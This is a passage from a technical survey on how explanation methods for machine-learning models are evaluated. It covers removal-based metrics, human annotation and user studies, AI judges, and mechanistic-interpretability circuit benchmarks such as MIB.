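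*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tested this by including random noise in a comparison of popular attribution methods. It concluded that the output falls both because the removed pixels carried information and because the procedure creates isolated pixels. The deletion score combines these two effects. Stassin and colleagues likewise found that methods with sparse, speckled maps usually ranked above the others, and that even a random map ranked well on one network.

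Petsiuk and colleagues write that the aim of deletion is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible", and their original design replaced removed parts with constant colours because blur was less effective at this. But a replacement that fools a classifier quickly may do so by making the image unnatural. Testers can partly correct for this by comparing each method with a random order that removes pieces of the same size and shape. For example, a method that removes large patches has to beat random removal of equally large patches.

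### Retraining and ROAD

In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester computes heat maps for all the training and test images, replaces the top-ranked pixels in each image, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network has trained on altered images, they are no longer unfamiliar to it. A larger loss of accuracy means that the explanation method found more informative pixels.

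However, the explanations describe the original network, not the retrained one. In the earlier case, a and b always have the same value and the model is 0.9a + 0.1c, so a correct explanation ranks a first. When ROAR removes a from the data, the new model can use b instead and predict just as well, which makes a appear unimportant even though the explanation was correct. ROAR therefore measures whether the remaining data still contain the information needed for the prediction, while the bank wants to know what its existing model uses.

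Another problem with retraining is that the new network can learn from the shape of the removed region. If a heat map covers a bird exactly, removing its top-ranked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the network can use to recognise birds. Its accuracy then stays high, so the method that outlined the bird best gets a poor score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that this leak strongly affects the results of removal tests. The shape of the removed region can affect them more than the pixel values that were in it.

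Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), keeps the original network. It fills each removed pixel with an estimate from the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the hole harder to see. Rong and colleagues report that different versions of the test then agree better, and that avoiding retraining reduces computation by up to 99%. That reduction is plausible, since ROAR with ten methods and five removal levels requires training 50 new networks. As with blur, a network may be able to recover a small missing detail from its surroundings.

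ROAR is now mainly of historical interest for tests of this kind. None of the three 2026 image papers above retrains the network for its removal tests. Møller and colleagues still use the 2018 combination of black for deletion and blur for insertion. Schinagl and colleagues average their main results over three replacement values and also check them with ROAD. *MambaLIFT* removes pixels in order of importance and then in reverse order, and reports the difference between the two curves.

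### When the metric works like the method

RISE is also the name of the explanation method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed in the same paper. It covers an image with thousands of random masks that darken parts of it, and records the probability of the class each time. A pixel's importance is the average probability over the images in which that pixel stayed visible. The method therefore learns what happens when parts of the image go dark, and the deletion test then checks what happens when parts of the image go dark. These are the paper's results for ResNet-50, a widely used image network:

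| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 |

Critics call removal-based scoring circular. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, argue that these metrics mostly measure how closely an explanation method resembles the metric. They add that the M4 benchmark acknowledges this about LIME, which also works by altering inputs.

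A method that resembles the test does not always win, though. The sliding square, a form of occlusion, also hides parts of the image, but it came last on both tests. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best result or tied for it in four of six comparisons, but LIME did badly on handwritten digits, with a deletion score of 0.388 against 0.120 for RISE. LIME's weakness may come from dividing images into large segments, as Petsiuk and colleagues suggest.

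An explanation method and a test overlap most when both measure the same thing. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, discuss Value Zeroing, which blanks one word's internal representation at a time and records the effect on a language model. They expect it to set the upper limit for scores on deletion and insertion tests that track the model's probabilities. That seems right for the first word removed, but later steps remove several words together, and the effects of removing each word alone may not predict the joint effect.

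If importance is defined as the effect of removing part of the input, a win by RISE shows that it predicts importance well. The win does not independently confirm that the explanation is right in any other sense. On the hand-made classifier discussed earlier, RISE scored slightly better than integrated gradients on insertion but recovered far fewer of the pixels that the network was built to use.

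### Training an explanation method on the score

If a good deletion score means a good explanation, one can search directly for the explanation with the best score. Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA), a 2025 method, runs this search separately for each image. Schinagl and colleagues instead train a network, AHA, to produce heat maps for a fixed classifier. During training, they hide and reveal regions of each image in the order given by AHA's heat map, and adjust AHA to lower the area under the deletion curve and raise the area under the insertion curve. Because the sorted order changes abruptly, they replace sorting with a smooth approximation. Once trained, AHA takes about 0.016 seconds per image on their hardware, compared with 13.6 seconds for MDA. Users can improve the result by training AHA for a few more steps on the image being explained.

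Møller and colleagues built a similar system, Ra-NEM, and make the fullest case for optimising the curves directly. They argue that if researchers accept the curves as a measure of faithfulness, this is more principled than hoping that a heuristic will do well on them. They concede that the scores depend on the replacement value and the number of steps, so Ra-NEM trains with three kinds of replacement and a randomly chosen number of visible pixels. Its explanations also did well on measures outside the training objective, and its heat maps, for instance, were the least affected by small amounts of noise in the image. On ResNet-50, deleting 16.8% of the input in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change the prediction, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for integrated gradients.

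The last result is less independent than it looks because it comes from another deletion test that replaces the removed parts with black. Schinagl and colleagues offer a better check, scoring four methods on the same 5,000 images with both the usual curves and ROAD. TIS and ViT-CX also work by removing parts of the input, but nobody optimised them for these curves.

| Method | Optimised for the curves | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD difference |
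|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | No | 0.486 | 0.463 |
| TIS | No | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| MDA | Yes | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| AHA | Yes | 0.716 | 0.555 |

MDA beats TIS on the score it optimises but loses to it on ROAD. AHA beats TIS on both, but its lead drops from 0.151 to 0.012 on ROAD. A difference in scale between the two measures can't explain this drop, because TIS leads ViT-CX by about 0.08 on both. Most of AHA's advantage therefore seems specific to the curves it was trained on. Schinagl and colleagues also show that AHA's maps match the outlines of objects well, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

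One reason to expect such a gap is that, as Schinagl and colleagues warn, an explainer trained to rank single pixels could exploit fine patterns that disrupt one particular network. It would then get an excellent deletion score by finding the classifier's weak points. To prevent this, they train AHA on regions of varying size and penalise isolated peaks in the heat map, which implies that the explanation with the best possible score is not the best explanation.

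The best score can mislead even without any such weakness. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a and b are both present. Otherwise, it outputs 0.6 if c is present and 0 if c is absent. All three inputs are present, so the output is 1.

| Order | Insertion area | Deletion area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | 0.567 | 0.500 | 0.067 |
| a, c, b | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 0.500 | 0.567 | −0.067 |

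Swapping a and b does not affect the results, so these rows cover every case. A method that optimises the difference puts c first, yet removing c alone would leave the output at 1, while removing a or b would lower it to 0.6. The best single input to keep is c, but the best pair is a and b, so no single ranking can give the best set of both sizes. Møller and colleagues prove that optimising the insertion curve finds the best set of every size if each best set contains the best set one size smaller. They accept that this condition is unrealistic for many models, but point out that any method that returns one heat map also relies on it.

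Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA against a known answer. They added a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses and retrained the classifier for one pass through the data. Its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%, so it had almost certainly learned to use the circle. They then applied the version of AHA they had trained on the original classifier. At first it highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. As they refined it on the new classifier's outputs, the heat map moved to the circle. So optimising the score can lead to the right explanation, though this evidence consists of example images for one class. The experiment also shows that an explainer trained on one classifier can keep describing it after that classifier has been retrained. Ra-NEM has a milder form of this weakness. It came only fifth on VGG16, an older image network,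 and Møller and colleagues suspect this is because it predicts heat maps without testing each new image.

A better score on these curves is therefore reasonable evidence of a better explanation if the method never used the curves. A method trained on them needs a different test, preferably on a model with a planted feature.

### Equal amounts of text for language models

Removing whole words from a text often leaves something no one would write. In 2023 Zhixue Zhao and Nikolaos Aletras proposed gentler versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which Zhao and Boxuan Shan adapted to text-generating models in 2024. These tests scale each word's attribution to between 0 and 1 and treat it as a probability. In Soft-NS, a word with an attribution of 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying and a 10% chance of having its internal representation blanked. In Soft-NC, the same word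 has a 90% chance of being blanked. Both tests compare the model's probabilities for the next word before and after blanking, then divide the difference by the change that results from blanking the whole text.

In January 2026 Huang and Chan pointed out that this can make the test keep more text for some explanations than for others. Suppose one method gives three words attributions of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, so the test keeps 1.5 words on average. If another method gives the squares of these numbers, 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04, the test keeps only 1.01 words on average. Both rank the words identically, but the first will usually get a better Soft-NS because the model sees more of the text.

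The effect on real film reviews was large. With the language model Llama, random attributions kept 80 words on average and ranked second of eight on Soft-NS, with a score of 0.132. DeepLIFT kept 20 words and scored 0.087. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, scored higher than the random attributions, and it kept 62 words.

Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's attributions to a power, chosen so that the results average to a target share of the text. In the example above, a target of 1.01 words out of three means squaring the first method's attributions and leaving the second's unchanged. The two methods then have the same attributions and get the same score, as they should. They repeat this for targets from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve.

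On the same film reviews, the corrected Soft-NS ranked random attributions last of nine methods. Attention, which uses the weights the model gives to words, rose from second-last to first. No method dominated across all the datasets.

The corrected Soft-NC is harder to trust. Random attributions still beat five of the eight real methods on the film reviews, and they ranked first on short sentences with another language model, Mistral. Equalising the number of blanked words does not make the altered text natural, a limitation Huang and Chan acknowledge. Random blanking may disrupt a text more than blanking a few related words does.

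There are also reasons for caution about Grad-ELLM's first place on this measure. With Llama, it averaged 0.919 over five datasets, ahead of DeepLIFT's 0.887. But on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, every method scored above 1.5 because blanking part of the text changed the output more than blanking all of it. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages about 0.55, behind Value Zeroing and attention at about 0.57. Huang and Chan also used these same scores to choose, for each dataset, how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses. They report that the methods they tested beat random attributions only when the target was more than half of the text.

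## Using human annotations, human subjects and AI judges

Removal tests cannot show whether an explanation makes sense to people or helps them do anything. To find that out, benchmark designers can have people mark the important parts of each input, run experiments in which people use the explanations, or have a language model rate the explanations in people's place.

### Outlines and marked passages

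Image annotators usually outline the object that gives a picture its label, as in the pointing game, while text annotators mark the words or sentences that support the answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven text datasets annotated this way. One contains 2,000 film reviews, with marked passages that show why a review is positive or negative.

ERASER scores an explanation by its overlap with the words that annotators marked. If annotators mark "superb acting throughout" and a method returns "superb acting", the two share two of three words, an overlap of 0.67. ERASER counts an overlap above 0.5 as a match. It also computes an F1 score over single words, which is 0.8 here.

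DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap measures plausibility, and *QUACKIE* (2020) argues that any score based on human annotations tends to measure plausibility too. ERASER also includes comprehensiveness and sufficiency to test faithfulness.

The rules for annotators can widen the gap. In e-SNLI, one of the seven datasets, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For "neither" pairs, annotators were allowed to mark words only in the second sentence. If a model compares the two sentences, a faithful explanation therefore loses points for marking words in the first. The annotators' marks also justify the correct answer, so when the model is wrong, they support an answer it did not choose.

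### One method, three scores

How well an explanation matches a human annotation depends on the model as well as the explanation method. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* by keeping the method fixed and changing the model. They trained a network to detect lung conditions in chest X-rays, then tuned one version so that its Grad-CAM heat maps fell inside outlines drawn by radiologists and another so that its heat maps fell outside.

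The table gives results for a collapsed lung area and for a widened central chest. AUC measures the model's accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The hit rate is the pointing-game score, measured against the radiologists' outlines.

| Version of the network | Collapsed area: AUC | Hit rate | Widened chest: AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
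| Tuned towards the outlines | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Tuned away from the outlines | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Grad-CAM would seem good if tested on the second network and useless if tested on the third, although the two networks are about equally accurate. An earlier study found that heat maps from popular methods matched radiologists' outlines poorly. Baniecki and colleagues suggest the fault may have been in the networks.

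The tuning in their experiment penalised heat maps that fell in the wrong place, so the networks may have learned to use different evidence, or they may use the same evidence but produce different maps. Either way, the hit rate does not measure the method alone. The effect was smaller with the other methods they tried. Across 12 combinations of network and method, each with and without pre-training, the two tunings usually changed the top-k score by less than 0.1.

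A correct explanation scores badly when the model relies on the background. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves on photographs whose backgrounds revealed which animal was shown. Suppose 90% of the evidence for "wolf" comes from the snow. A faithful heat map then puts only 10% of its mass inside the animal's outline, for a mass score of 0.1. A method that ignores the model and highlights the animal scores 1, so the benchmark ranks it above the faithful method even though it hides the model's fault.

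### What agreement between annotators means

ERASER reports agreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The values range from 0.62 for a set of yes-or-no questions to 0.85 for a set of factual claims, though the second figure comes from only 24 documents. DeYoung and colleagues call this substantial agreement or better.

Some of these figures are probably too high. For the yes-or-no questions, DeYoung and colleagues compared each of three annotators with a majority vote that included that annotator's own vote. If all three marked half the words at random, each would still agree with the majority on 75% of the words, which gives a kappa of 0.5. If they marked a tenth of the words at random, kappa would be about 0.26.

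Even perfect agreement among annotators would show only that they read the text and the instructions in the same way. In a position paper, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that people construct every ground truth through choices about who labels the data, which categories they use and how to combine their answers. In one example, a classifier of the Martian surface was 74% accurate with 14 types of terrain and 92% with five. The right set depends on what the map is for. They also object to majority votes, which can turn a real difference of opinion into a single label.

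The paper is about machine learning in general, but its argument also applies to marked passages. Suppose a film review reads "dull plot, superb acting", and one annotator marks "superb" while two mark "superb acting". A method that returns "superb" gets an F1 score of 1 against the first annotator and 0.67 against the majority. A method that returns "superb acting" gets 0.67 against the first annotator and 1 against the majority. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on which annotations are used as the reference, and readers cannot see this if a benchmark publishes only the majority vote.

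Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results. For an explanation benchmark, this means releasing each annotator's marks and reporting whether the ranking of methods changes with the annotator. Their claim that *every* ground truth is constructed applies less strongly to networks with hand-set weights, because the weights are known exactly. The benchmark's makers still choose how to turn those weights into attributions, as with the order of removal in XAI-Units.

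### Can people predict the model?

Experiments with people don't need a reference explanation because they measure what someone can do after seeing an explanation. Many measure simulatability, which is how well a person given the explanation can predict the model's outputs. In a forward test, participants predict the output for a new input. In a counterfactual test, they see an input with its output and predict the model's output for a changed version of that input.

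*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) ran both tests with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and people's incomes as above or below $50,000. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The model was wrong on half the inputs, so participants could not succeed by giving the true answer.

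The 2,166 responses contained little sign of improvement. Only two of 20 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. In the first, LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points, from an average of about 71%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. In the second, a method that explains an output by showing a similar known example added 9.5 points on counterfactual tests. LIME added only 1 point on film reviews.

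Another weakness is that every participant predicted first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this by assigning each participant to only one condition. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks, with about 30 people per condition in each task. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs and heat maps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heat maps.

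The score, called utility, is the accuracy of participants who saw heat maps divided by the accuracy of those who did not. On the husky and wolf task, people without heat maps averaged 61.6% over the three rounds and people with Grad-CAM averaged 82.5%, so Grad-CAM's utility is 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
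| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heat map made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heat maps helped most with the husky classifier, which relied on the wrong part of the image. No method helped with the fox classifier. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map can show that a classifier uses the ears, but not which ear shape it associates with each kind of fox. They found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

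Low utility does not prove that an explanation is wrong, since participants may fail to use a correct one. *CoAX* (2026) examined how 20 undergraduates reasoned about a model that rated wine quality. Some used a rough rule, such as ignoring acidity after it had seemed unimportant in an earlier case. An attribution that is correct for one wine can mislead someone who applies it to the next.

### Spotting errors and deciding better

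People often use explanations to decide whether to accept a model's answer. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this use in *HIVE*, through 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a picture of a bird with the model's prediction and an explanation, but without the species name, and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

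Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but they had no group without explanations, so they cannot rule out that participants assumed a computer is usually right. Their second task is more informative. Participants saw four classes, each with a heat map, and chose the one they thought correct. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

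This is a problem for anyone who hopes to catch errors with heat maps, but it is not evidence that the heat maps were unfaithful, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer shows why the model chose it. When Kim and colleagues asked participants which class the model had chosen, participants were right on 53.6% of the model's incorrect predictions.

HIVE also compares heat maps with ProtoPNet, which matches parts of a picture to patches from its training images. Participants who saw ProtoPNet's explanations chose the correct class 54.5% of the time when the model was right. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the strength of each match and sorted the patches by class, so participants did not see the process the model follows. The 54.5% score therefore applies to ProtoPNet as HIVE displayed it.

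Experimenters can also plant an error and see whether people find it. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), participants work with a model of bicycle demand trained on incomplete data. They must identify the range of a feature's values where the model is wrong. The correct answer is the range where the model differs most from one trained on all the data.

An explanation can improve people's decisions only if it tells them something they could not work out themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimated this extra information for earlier experiments. In tasks where people judged whether a text was positive or negative, most types of explanation offered almost none, which helps explain why they had little effect. The paper suggests first testing a few people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lacked, which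 would take little effort and help avoid a pointless study.

### People against metrics, and the price of asking them

Results from human-subject studies agree poorly with automatic metrics. Kim and colleagues measured how well Grad-CAM maps fitted the object in three ways, including the pointing game, and found almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the prediction. Colin and colleagues compared utility with deletion scores and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were the least useful to people.

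The second comparison covers only six methods per task, so the negative relationship is uncertain. It is plausible, because speckled heat maps tend to do well on deletion tests but are hard for people to read. The relationship does not show that deletion scores mismeasure faithfulness, since an explanation can be both faithful and unreadable. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) calls the link between an explanation's correctness and people's understanding "largely untested".

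Asking people what they think of an explanation cannot replace testing whether it helps them. Hase and Bansal's participants rated explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the model gave its output, but the ratings did not detectably predict whether participants then got the answer right. An explanation that combined four methods was among the highest rated, yet it raised accuracy on the income data by only 0.33 points.

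These experiments are fairly cheap. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a Grad-CAM study with 50 people, and Colin and colleagues put the price at about $50 per method and task. But small studies cannot separate similar methods. Individual scores in HIVE typically varied by about 30 percentage points, so with 50 people per method, a gap of less than about 12 points could easily be due to chance. Halving that margin takes 200 people per method.

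Kim and colleagues say that the real obstacles are the time and expertise needed to design a study and its interface. Stefanowski had a similar experience with the animal survey. The heat maps' different graphic styles confused people in the pilot, so his student redrew them all in one style. He also cites a review in which 97% of papers said that explanations serve users, though most had not tested this with users. Computing a deletion score requires no recruitment, ethics approval or pilot, which is probably why so many authors evaluate their methods only with scores of this kind.

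### AI judges

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model GPT-5.4 to rate explanations of models for tabular data. The judge receives a description of the task, the names of the model and the explanation method, some of the input values and the explanation. It scores the explanation from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions: simplicity, clarity, adequacy for the task, help in trusting the model the right amount, usefulness for action, transparency, faithfulness and overall interpretability.

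Each prompt also gives the judge one of four personas: a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user without technical knowledge. The end-user persona rated explanations 1.84 points lower on simplicity than the developer persona did. That is the expected direction, but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues did not compare the personas with real managers or developers.

They did compare the average ratings with those of 48 people recruited online and found a rank correlation of 0.693. This number rests on four explanations of a single case, each rated on eight dimensions, which makes 32 pairs of averages. A correlation calculated this way can be high even if the judge cannot tell good explanations from bad ones:

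| | Clarity, explanation 1 | Clarity, explanation 2 | Transparency, explanation 1 | Transparency, explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Judge | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

In this invented example, the judge and people disagree on both dimensions about which explanation is better. The rank correlation over the four pairs is still 0.6, because the judge and people both give higher scores for clarity than for transparency. In the real data, the correlation within a single dimension ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.89 for usefulness for action. These figures mean little because there were only four explanations, so a perfect 1.0 would occur by chance one time in 24. The study therefore shows that the judge and people broadly agree about which qualities explanations tend to have, but not that the judge can rank explanations as people would.

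### Can a judge see faithfulness?

A judge given only the inputs, the output and the explanation lacks the information it needs to rate faithfulness. The two earlier models, 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c and 0.9a + 0.1c, both output 1 when all inputs equal 1. With a replacement value of 0, the attributions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are correct for the first model but wrong for the second, which ignores b. The judge receives the same information in both cases, so any rating it gives must be wrong for one of them, and a human expert would do no better. Setting b to 0 and running the model would reveal the difference, because the output would fall to 0.7 for the first model and stay at 1 for the second.

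A judge can notice some errors without running anything, such as attributions that should add up to the output but don't. It can also rely on what it knows about the method, and the ratings in XAI-Arena suggest that the judge there did. The choice of explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings, with SHAP highest and LIME 2.23 points lower. If SHAP is more faithful on average, such ratings will often be right, but they reflect the method's reputation and would be no help with a new method. Showing the judge the same numbers twice, labelled SHAP once and LIME once, could test for this.

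Adding a plot to the text raised the ratings on all eight dimensions, including faithfulness. Because the plot showed the same explanation, it may have made the explanation clearer but could not have made it more faithful.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also compared the faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME with scores on a removal test and found a very weak correlation in the wrong direction (−0.127). The ratings correlated strongly with stability, at up to 0.749, but the researchers note that this may only reflect SHAP doing better than LIME on both. They regard AI ratings as a complement to metrics and human studies.

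Agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that their scores are valid. GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 4.7's scores for faithfulness had a correlation of 0.707, which could come from training on the same material about SHAP. On simplicity, which a judge can assess from the text, GPT-5.4's scores agreed well with Claude's (0.797) but hardly at all with those of the smaller Mistral Small 4 (0.090). Researchers also use language models in place of people in prediction tests, but the models can bypass the explanation, according to the title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

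### Choosing between them

A hospital with an X-ray classifier might use human annotations, human subjects and AI judges. Radiologists' outlines are the right reference for checking whether the classifier and its heat maps together point to the tissue a radiologist would examine. A poor match is a reason to investigate the classifier, and changing the explanation method until the match improves could hide a real fault. The hospital should have several radiologists outline the tissue in each image separately and keep all the outlines.

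Testing whether heat maps help radiologists catch a classifier's mistakes requires an experiment with radiologists. They should see both cases the classifier gets wrong and cases it gets right, and a comparison group should work without heat maps. Results from online volunteers looking at birds are a poor guide to whether heat maps help radiologists.

An AI judge is useful before radiologists review the explanations. For example, it can find confusing wording in 20 drafts of a written explanation, so that radiologists review only the best two. The hospital should not use the judge's faithfulness score to choose those two. To find out whether the explanations are faithful, the hospital needs a test that runs the classifier, such as one with a mark planted in the training X-rays.

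## Testing claims about a network's internal parts

An explanation can also identify the parts inside a network that produced an output, or describe what their activity represents. Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability. They test such claims by changing the activity of particular parts and observing the effect on the output.

One such claim is that a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections, carries out a given task. In a language model the main parts are attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and MLP blocks, which transform the information held at each word. The most studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, and it performs indirect object identification (IOI). For example, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Kevin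 Wang and colleagues traced the circuit by hand to 26 heads. Some detect that John appears twice, others steer the model away from John, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

The standard test of a circuit keeps it running and replaces the activity of everything else. It has three steps:

1. Run the whole model and record how strongly it prefers "Mary" to "John".
2. Replace the activity of every part with its activity on another prompt, one with different names, and record the preference again. This is the floor.
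3. Let the circuit compute normally, replace everything outside it, and record the preference a third time.

faithfulness = (circuit − floor) / (whole model − floor)

If the preference is 3 for the whole model, −1 for the floor and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75. Testers can replace activity with activity from another prompt (called resampling), the average over many prompts, or zero. As with deleted pixels, the replacement may put the network in a state unlike any that occurred in training.

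### Three sources of a known circuit

Tracr (2023) produces the compiled transformers mentioned earlier, for example from a program that sorts its input. The role of every part is known, but the weights look nothing like those that training produces. InterpBench (2024) compromises by training transformers to carry a specified circuit. The training swaps activity between the network's runs on two inputs. Swaps inside the circuit must change the output as the program dictates, while swaps elsewhere must leave it unchanged.

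Even a built-in circuit can be written down in more than one way. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted ten InterpBench circuits into lists of connections. The published graph of one circuit had 30 connections, but keeping only those can lose part of the computation. To reproduce the original outputs, they kept every outgoing connection of each part in the circuit, which made 587. If a method returned many of the 557 added connections, those connections would count as errors under the published graph but as correct under the longer list.

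Circuits found by hand come from ordinary trained models, so they are more realistic, but nobody can be sure they are complete. Geng and colleagues found that the published IOI circuit gave the same answer as GPT-2 on 99% of test prompts. On a task about completing Python documentation, the published circuit matched its model on only 34% of prompts, and circuits of the same size from three of four automated methods matched it slightly more often on average. A benchmark that treats the published Python circuit as the right answer would give lower scores to methods that improve on it.

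### MIB and its two tracks

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, appeared in 2025 and has become the field's main public comparison. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. MIB covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and four main tasks (IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions). It uses only the pairs of model and task where the model is at least 75% accurate. Part of the test data is private, and the private IOI prompts contain names that are not in the public data.

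On MIB's circuit track, a method ranks a model's parts or connections by importance. MIB uses the ranking to build circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and computes the faithfulness of each. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1 at every size and another's have 1.5, the first method gets a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0, while the second gets a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5. CPR therefore ranks the second method higher, although its circuits favour the correct answer more strongly than the model does.

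This overshoot is easy to produce. GPT-2 also has "negative name movers", which lower the scores of names that appear earlier in the text. Leaving these components out of the circuit raises the score for the right name, so a high CPR can come from omitting parts that the model uses.

In the original results, the best circuits came from methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of each replacement and from methods that learn which parts to keep. The leading gradient method was EAP-IG, which applies integrated gradients to connections inside the network. It improves on plain edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses a single gradient.

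MIB also includes an InterpBench score for recovering a known circuit, which does not match the faithfulness results. EAP can estimate the effect of replacing activity either with averages or with activity from another prompt. The version that uses another prompt had a better CMD on all 11 combinations of model and task, but a slightly worse InterpBench score (0.73 against 0.78). MIB's faithfulness test also uses activity from another prompt, so part of that version's CMD advantage is probably due to its similarity to the test, as happened with deletion scores.

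### How the standings changed

Three teams entered eight methods in a shared task on MIB in 2025. One team averaged the rankings of several methods and got the best CPR scores, including 2.43 for IOI on GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team removed connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, and did especially well on CMD. Arad and colleagues concluded that the best method depended on the metric.

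*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which introduced the MAttr method, reports that MAttr was first on the official leaderboard by September 2026, with an average score of 5.6. EAP-IG's CPR scores in the shared task average about 1.6. It seems almost certain that the 5.6 is also a CPR. If so, MAttr's circuits favour the correct answer several times more strongly than the models they are supposed to explain.

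*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) examined circuits released by MAttr's makers and found that most of their CPR lead was overshoot. The circuits did badly on CMD, averaging about 0.92 over 12 combinations, compared with 0.24 for a rival method, JuntaLearner. Random circuits in the shared task scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The comparison is not exact, because the released circuits consist of whole parts rather than single connections and the test set was the public one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also made JuntaLearner, but the problem follows from the definition of CPR, so it does not depend on which method they prefer.

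CPR and CMD both give the step from 1% to 2% of the model the same weight as the step from 50% to 51%, although a circuit is meant to be small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare a ranking that recovers the behaviour with the smallest circuits and one that recovers nothing until the circuit includes about 1% of the model and then overshoots. The second ranking scores slightly better on both CPR and CMD. A score that caps faithfulness at 1 and spaces the circuit sizes logarithmically gives the first ranking 0.76 and the second 0.59.

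### Features and sparse autoencoders

MIB's other track tests claims about what a network's activity represents. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features that describe the activity better. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a few active features chosen from a large set. For example, one feature might be active only when the text mentions a city in Asia. Nobody has a list of the features a model actually uses.

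MIB checks whether a proposed feature behaves like the variable it is supposed to represent. Suppose a method identifies a feature as the place where Llama stores a city's continent. The tester runs the model on a prompt about Tokyo, copies that feature's activity into a run on "Paris is on the continent of", and checks whether the answer becomes "Asia". The score is the share of cases in which the output changes as expected.

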